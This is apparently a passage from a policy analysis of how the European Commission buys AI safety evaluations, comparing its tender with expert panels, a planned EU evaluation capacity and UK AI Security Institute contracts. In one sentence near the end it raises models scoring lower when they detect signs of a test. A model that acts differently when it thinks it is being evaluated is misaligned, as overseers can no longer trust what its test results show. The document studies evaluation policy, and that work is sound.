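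Appointed experts could do more for Europe than the table suggests. The Commission can get them employee-level access to a model, which few outsiders ever have, so each appointment is also a chance to train someone. The Commission could add a less experienced researcher from a European university to every team. At €100,000 a year, six weeks of the researcher's time would cost about €11,500, compared with about €69,000 for the four specialists in the earlier example. The researcher would have to meet the same rules on independence and confidentiality, and might slow the team down a little.

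The panel does best on continuity, though it provides continuing advice rather than research capacity. Its members can tell the Office that a test is poor, but they have no shared software or staff to build a better one.

### Should the Commission keep its tests private?

The tender does badly on publication mainly because the Commission decided to keep the new tests private. One good argument for that decision is that leaks can distort a score in either direction.

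Suppose a contractor writes 200 prompts asking a model to manipulate someone, and the model complies with 80 of them. If the provider obtains the prompts, it can train the model to refuse all 200. The success rate on these prompts then falls from 40 percent to zero, but a user who words the request differently may succeed as often as before.

In a test of knowledge, a leak has the opposite effect. A model that can answer 40 percent of 400 difficult questions will score 55 percent if it has learned the answers to 100 of them from its training data. It then looks more dangerous than it is, so keeping the questions secret also protects honest providers, who may otherwise have to pay for unnecessary safeguards.

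The second argument is that some tests are dangerous to publish. A good risk model for biological weapons identifies the steps at which most attempts fail, and the questions based on it show what someone would need to know to get past them. The argument is strong for Lots 1 and 2 and weaker for manipulation, and it hardly applies to tests of discrimination.

However, outsiders cannot correct a private test. If someone had marked a wrong answer as correct in the railway example, the test could keep producing the wrong score for three years.

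Founders Pledge argues that regulators need results they can compare across models and companies, and that they must learn from earlier rounds of testing. If the Commission keeps both its questions and its settings secret, outsiders also cannot compare its results with British or American ones.

Private work is also a poor basis for a research career, because a university group that spends three years writing secret tests will have little to show the next funder. In its call for the January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, the European Commission asks how to take evaluators' non-public work into account when judging their track record.

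Google reduced Gemini's compliance on FAR.AI's manipulation test only after FAR.AI disclosed the result, so disclosure did some good. But to find out whether the model had become safer in general, a tester would need prompts that Google had never seen.

The Commission could largely satisfy both arguments by publishing some parts of a test and keeping others secret. Its notice describes the new evaluation tools as "private", but not the risk models, the reference procedure or the reporting template. The Commission could publish the procedure, the template, the human baseline scores and an outline of each risk model, and keep the live questions secret. It could also replace a quarter of the questions each year and publish the retired ones where that is safe. Panel members without ties to the contractor could check the unpublished material in confidence.

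Thresholds are harder to deal with because a provider that knows the limit can aim to land just below it, but a company facing a fine can fairly expect to know the standard in advance. The Commission would probably do best to publish thresholds and warn that it will also consider other evidence.

### What the auditors found in 2022

The Commission relied heavily on outside expertise long before it had an AI Office. In special report 17/2022, *External consultants at the European Commission*, the European Court of Auditors concluded that the Commission's management of consultants did not fully ensure value for money.

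The audit concentrated on contracts from 2017 to 2019 for consultancy, studies, evaluations and research, and left out IT support. In those three years the Commission signed 8,009 such contracts, worth €2.7 billion, with 2,769 suppliers. The annual total rose from €799 million in 2017 to €971 million in 2020. Consultancy made up 72 percent of the three-year total and research 6 percent.

The European Court of Auditors reviewed 20 contracts from four departments and interviewed staff in several others. DG CNECT was not among them, and 57 percent of the money came from the budget heading for relations with the rest of the world. The report is therefore evidence about the Commission's general habits, and applying its findings to AI testing requires inference.

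The auditors found no fault with the tender procedures in the contracts they reviewed, and the Commission had paid only after receiving work of adequate quality. Their main criticism concerned the decision to outsource. The Commission had guidance on how much work it could outsource for studies and evaluations, but none for consultancy and research, which together made up 78 percent of the spending. The safety tender would probably have fallen into one of the categories without guidance, because "evaluation" here usually means judging an EU programme or policy.

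The auditors also warned of overdependence on a few suppliers. The ten largest received €600.1 million, or 22 percent of the total, according to The Brussels Times' *EU auditors*. Suppliers that win one contract gain experience that helps them win the next. In one case the Commission paid a firm €1.1 million to draw up tender documents for construction work, and a year later awarded it a €3 million contract to supervise the same work.

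The AI Office could face the same problem in 2028. By then, the current contractors will know the private tests, the reasons for the thresholds and the officials who use them. A rival bidder will know none of this unless the Office has staff who learned it during the first contracts and can explain it. Relying on the contractors for this knowledge would make the next tender less competitive.

Most of the recommendations on retained knowledge concern the beginning and end of a contract. The auditors wanted departments to analyse whether consultants need to pass their knowledge on to staff, and to draw lessons from every completed assignment. At the time, departments did not assess consultants' performance consistently, and they shared their assessments only for studies and evaluations.

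In its reply to the auditors, the Commission accepted every recommendation but saw no case for fundamental reform. It promised to make clear that departments must consider knowledge transfer when they conclude a contract, and to explore an optional clause on it for its model contracts. The auditors' target date was December 2023, and the safety tender opened 19 months later, so it should have benefited from these changes. The joint workshops are consistent with the promise, but it isn't publicly known whether the contracts contain such a clause.

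Brian Gray, a former head of the Commission's internal audit service, defended outsourcing in the same Brussels Times article. He said the Commission has far too few staff to do all the work that consultants do, or to acquire and update the necessary range of skills. He also thought competition between the successful consultancies was fierce enough to keep prices down. His first point applies well to the AI Office, which could not replace its contractors with 40 people. The second is less convincing for biological tests, where the Commission may have had few bidders.

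National governments agreed that fundamental reform was unnecessary, but in the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on Special Report No 17/2022* (2022), they encouraged the Commission to widen its pool of experts where appropriate. They also expected it to share consultants' results with other EU institutions and encouraged it to publish them as far as confidentiality allows. The confidentiality exception covers the private tests but would not cover a reporting template.

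A search found no published check on whether the Commission had kept its promises. The European Court of Auditors followed up the recommendations from its 2021 special reports in its annual report for 2024. If it keeps to that schedule, it should follow up those from 2022 in its annual report for 2025.

### The planned EU evaluation capacity

The Commission has since proposed something closer to a research institution. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adopted on 7 July, the Commission wrote that most leading organisations that test models for others before release are outside the EU. It called having some of that expertise and the accompanying infrastructure inside the Union "a matter of urgency".

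The remedy is a dedicated call to establish "an EU evaluation capacity for AI models that must include cybersecurity". The European Commission's press release, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says the purpose is to foster "homegrown expertise" and that the Commission expects the capacity to be operational in 2027.

The new capacity would build on knowledge in the Member States and test models for systemic risks, possibly including biological ones. Providers could engage it as an external evaluator under the Code of Practice, giving them a European option. It would also warn of emerging risks and support the AI Office's supervision. The Commission says it will not be a conformity assessment body, so it would supply evidence but not certify legal compliance.

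The plan also includes a separate project, a secure testing platform that ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are to develop by the end of 2026. Organisations such as hospitals and electricity companies could use it to try out AI tools for defending their networks. They would need their own access to the models and would pay their own costs. The Commission says the platform is not for checking compliance with the AI Act.

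The Commission has not published a budget for the evaluation capacity, although it did put figures on other parts of the plan, such as about €200 million for research and development on AI and cybersecurity by the end of the EU's current long-term budget in 2027. The capacity is supposed to start work that same year. Anything after that, including successors to the safety contracts, depends on the negotiations over the next long-term budget.

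Its form is also unclear. ECO's *Comissão Europeia vai criar estrutura para avaliar modelos de IA* (2026) describes the capacity as a new body and compares it with the British institute, but the Commission had not yet answered the newspaper's questions about it. The word "call" could mean a call for tenders or a call for grant proposals. Under a service contract, the Commission would normally own the results, whereas under a grant the organisations doing the work would normally own them and could use them to win other clients and train students.

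Two searches had found no published call by early December 2026. The safety tender took 207 days from the opening of bids to the first award news. If the Commission opened a call in early January 2027 and moved as fast, the winner would be known around August and would have less than five months to become operational in 2027. An existing institute with staff and computers might manage that, but a new organisation almost certainly could not.

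The plan also said the Commission would propose criteria for external evaluators, and the workshop report the Commission published in October gives the AI Office's current view of them. This may become awkward later, because the Office would be scoring both an evaluator the Commission had set up and that evaluator's commercial rivals. Public funding would at least make the new evaluator less dependent on fees from the companies it tests.

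Of the five tests, the capacity should do well on spread, because that is its purpose. Continuity depends on money the Commission has not yet promised, and publication and reuse depend on the call. The Commission describes the capacity's work mostly in terms of the AI Act, such as supporting providers with their obligations and assisting the Office. So even the project meant to build European expertise could become compliance support unless the call also funds open research.

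### What the UK's AI Security Institute buys

The UK's AI Security Institute buys similar services but treats them as research. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which publishes some of its purchasing plans and awards.

In January 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced that it was considering a framework agreement for "Frontier AI Research Services", estimated at £19.5 million over three years. A framework agreement sets terms with several suppliers, and the buyer can then order work from them. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) lists subjects ranging from chemistry and biology to persuasion, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. The department also wanted suppliers who could provide study participants, which would help with human baselines and uplift studies. The budget for the EU's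 Lot 1 can barely cover such work.

£19.5 million is roughly €23 million (at about €1.17 to the pound), or two and a half times the EU's safety tender. But the announcement was only an invitation to a market meeting. The department expected to publish a contract notice in May 2025 but was not obliged to, and it is unclear whether the framework went ahead.

In a second purchase, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) contracted Rethink Priorities UK for research and evaluations on models' cyber and autonomous capabilities. It signed the contract on 1 July 2025, nine days before the EU tender opened. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) puts the contract's value at £5 million, twice the first estimate. The department received 18 bids, 13 from small and medium-sized enterprises. It gave quality 70 percent of the marks,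 price 20 percent and social value 10 percent.

The British contract's subjects overlap with the EU's Lots 2 and 3, on cyber offence and loss of control. Those lots have a combined budget of €3.8 million, compared with about €5.8 million for the British contract. The notice doesn't give the contract's length, so the British institute may be paying more per year or buying for longer.

The 18 bids are the most useful figure for Europe. They suggest that plenty of organisations want this kind of work and that small ones can compete for it. But the notice doesn't show how many were good. The purchase also went through an existing British government purchasing system for AI, so the bidders may not be the ones who would answer a Commission tender. The number of bids for the EU tender isn't public.

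The British purchases show that a government can buy AI evaluations as research, give quality most of the weight in scoring bids and publish the number of bidders. Award notices cover price and procedure, so they don't establish whether the purchases created lasting capacity. Assessing that would require finding out what the contractor published, whom it trained and what the institute's staff learned.

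The comparison also does not establish that the AI Office should copy the British institute, which has no AI Act to enforce. The institute's test results do not lead to fines, so it can run exploratory studies and publish uncertain findings without worrying about whether they would stand up in court. The Office needs tests that can withstand challenge by an opposing expert, so it may reasonably prefer a well-documented method to a promising new one.

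Contracts also don't explain the British institute's better access to models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that, as of May 2026, the British institute had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos directly and the AI Office had not. The Commission now has the legal power to demand access, which the British institute lacks.

The British institute is also less secure than its budget suggests. Founders Pledge warns that political support for it has weakened and that a government could quickly dismantle what took years to build. The charity has a stake in this warning because it funds communications work defending British AI safety policy. But it is right about the legal risk, since a minister can reorganise a directorate, whereas abolishing the EU's scientific panel would require changing the AI Act.

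### Should a regulator pay for research at all?

The Commission is arguably right to buy compliance support. The AI Office's job is to enforce a law, and its €9 million comes from a programme for deploying technology. If officials spent the money on open-ended research, they might have interesting papers by 2028 but no usable test for the case they were working on. Enforcement needs work that is on time, confidential and easy to defend, and good research often doesn't meet those needs because it is late, public and inconclusive.

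Researchers can also get funding from other sources, such as the EU's Horizon Europe programme, which included a 2025 call for new ways of evaluating the capabilities and risks of general-purpose models. According to the call text reproduced by Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for EU research funding, the expected outcomes include support for the AI Office's own evaluations and methods that providers, policymakers and public institutions can use. Grant programmes normally choose projects by peer review and expect researchers to publish. Grant recipients also don't have to worry about losing their next contract if they write that one of the Office's tests is useless.

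On this view, the Office should buy what it needs, as the environmental inspector buys water samples. The tender's poor marks on publication and spread would not be a failure, because another budget covers both.

The weakness of this argument is that it assumes somebody else is already producing evaluators for the Office to hire. The Commission said in July 2026 that most leading evaluators are outside the EU, and it had just chosen an American organisation to lead its biological lot. A Horizon project usually lasts three or four years, so researchers who applied in 2025 may finish after the safety contracts end. Grant-funded academics also rarely get deep access to the most advanced models, and they cannot learn from the Commission's private tests. The contracts and appointments therefore offer experience that the grant programme cannot easily provide.

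Enforcement also raises unsettled research questions. The Office has to determine how much a model's score falls when it detects signs of a test, which laboratory steps a novice cannot manage, and how large a gap between a model's results in two languages is serious. A contractor who only applies existing methods will leave these questions open, and officials will then have to defend uncertain findings before a judge.

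The first argument is right about who should pay for open-ended research, but enforcement contracts could still produce material that helps other researchers, and much of it would be cheap. Five percent of the tender's budget, about €454,000, would pay one specialist €150,000 a year for the full three years. That person could document the methods of all six lots for publication, train Office staff to run the tests and prepare retired questions for release. The contractors would lose some testing time, but the Office would depend less on them when it next invites bids.

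The Commission could also connect its two budgets by letting researchers with Horizon grants use the retired tests and the Lot 6 software for agents, and asking them to look for faults. It might need the contractors' permission to share tools they already had. The Office would get free criticism of its methods, and more European researchers would learn how such tests work before the next tender.
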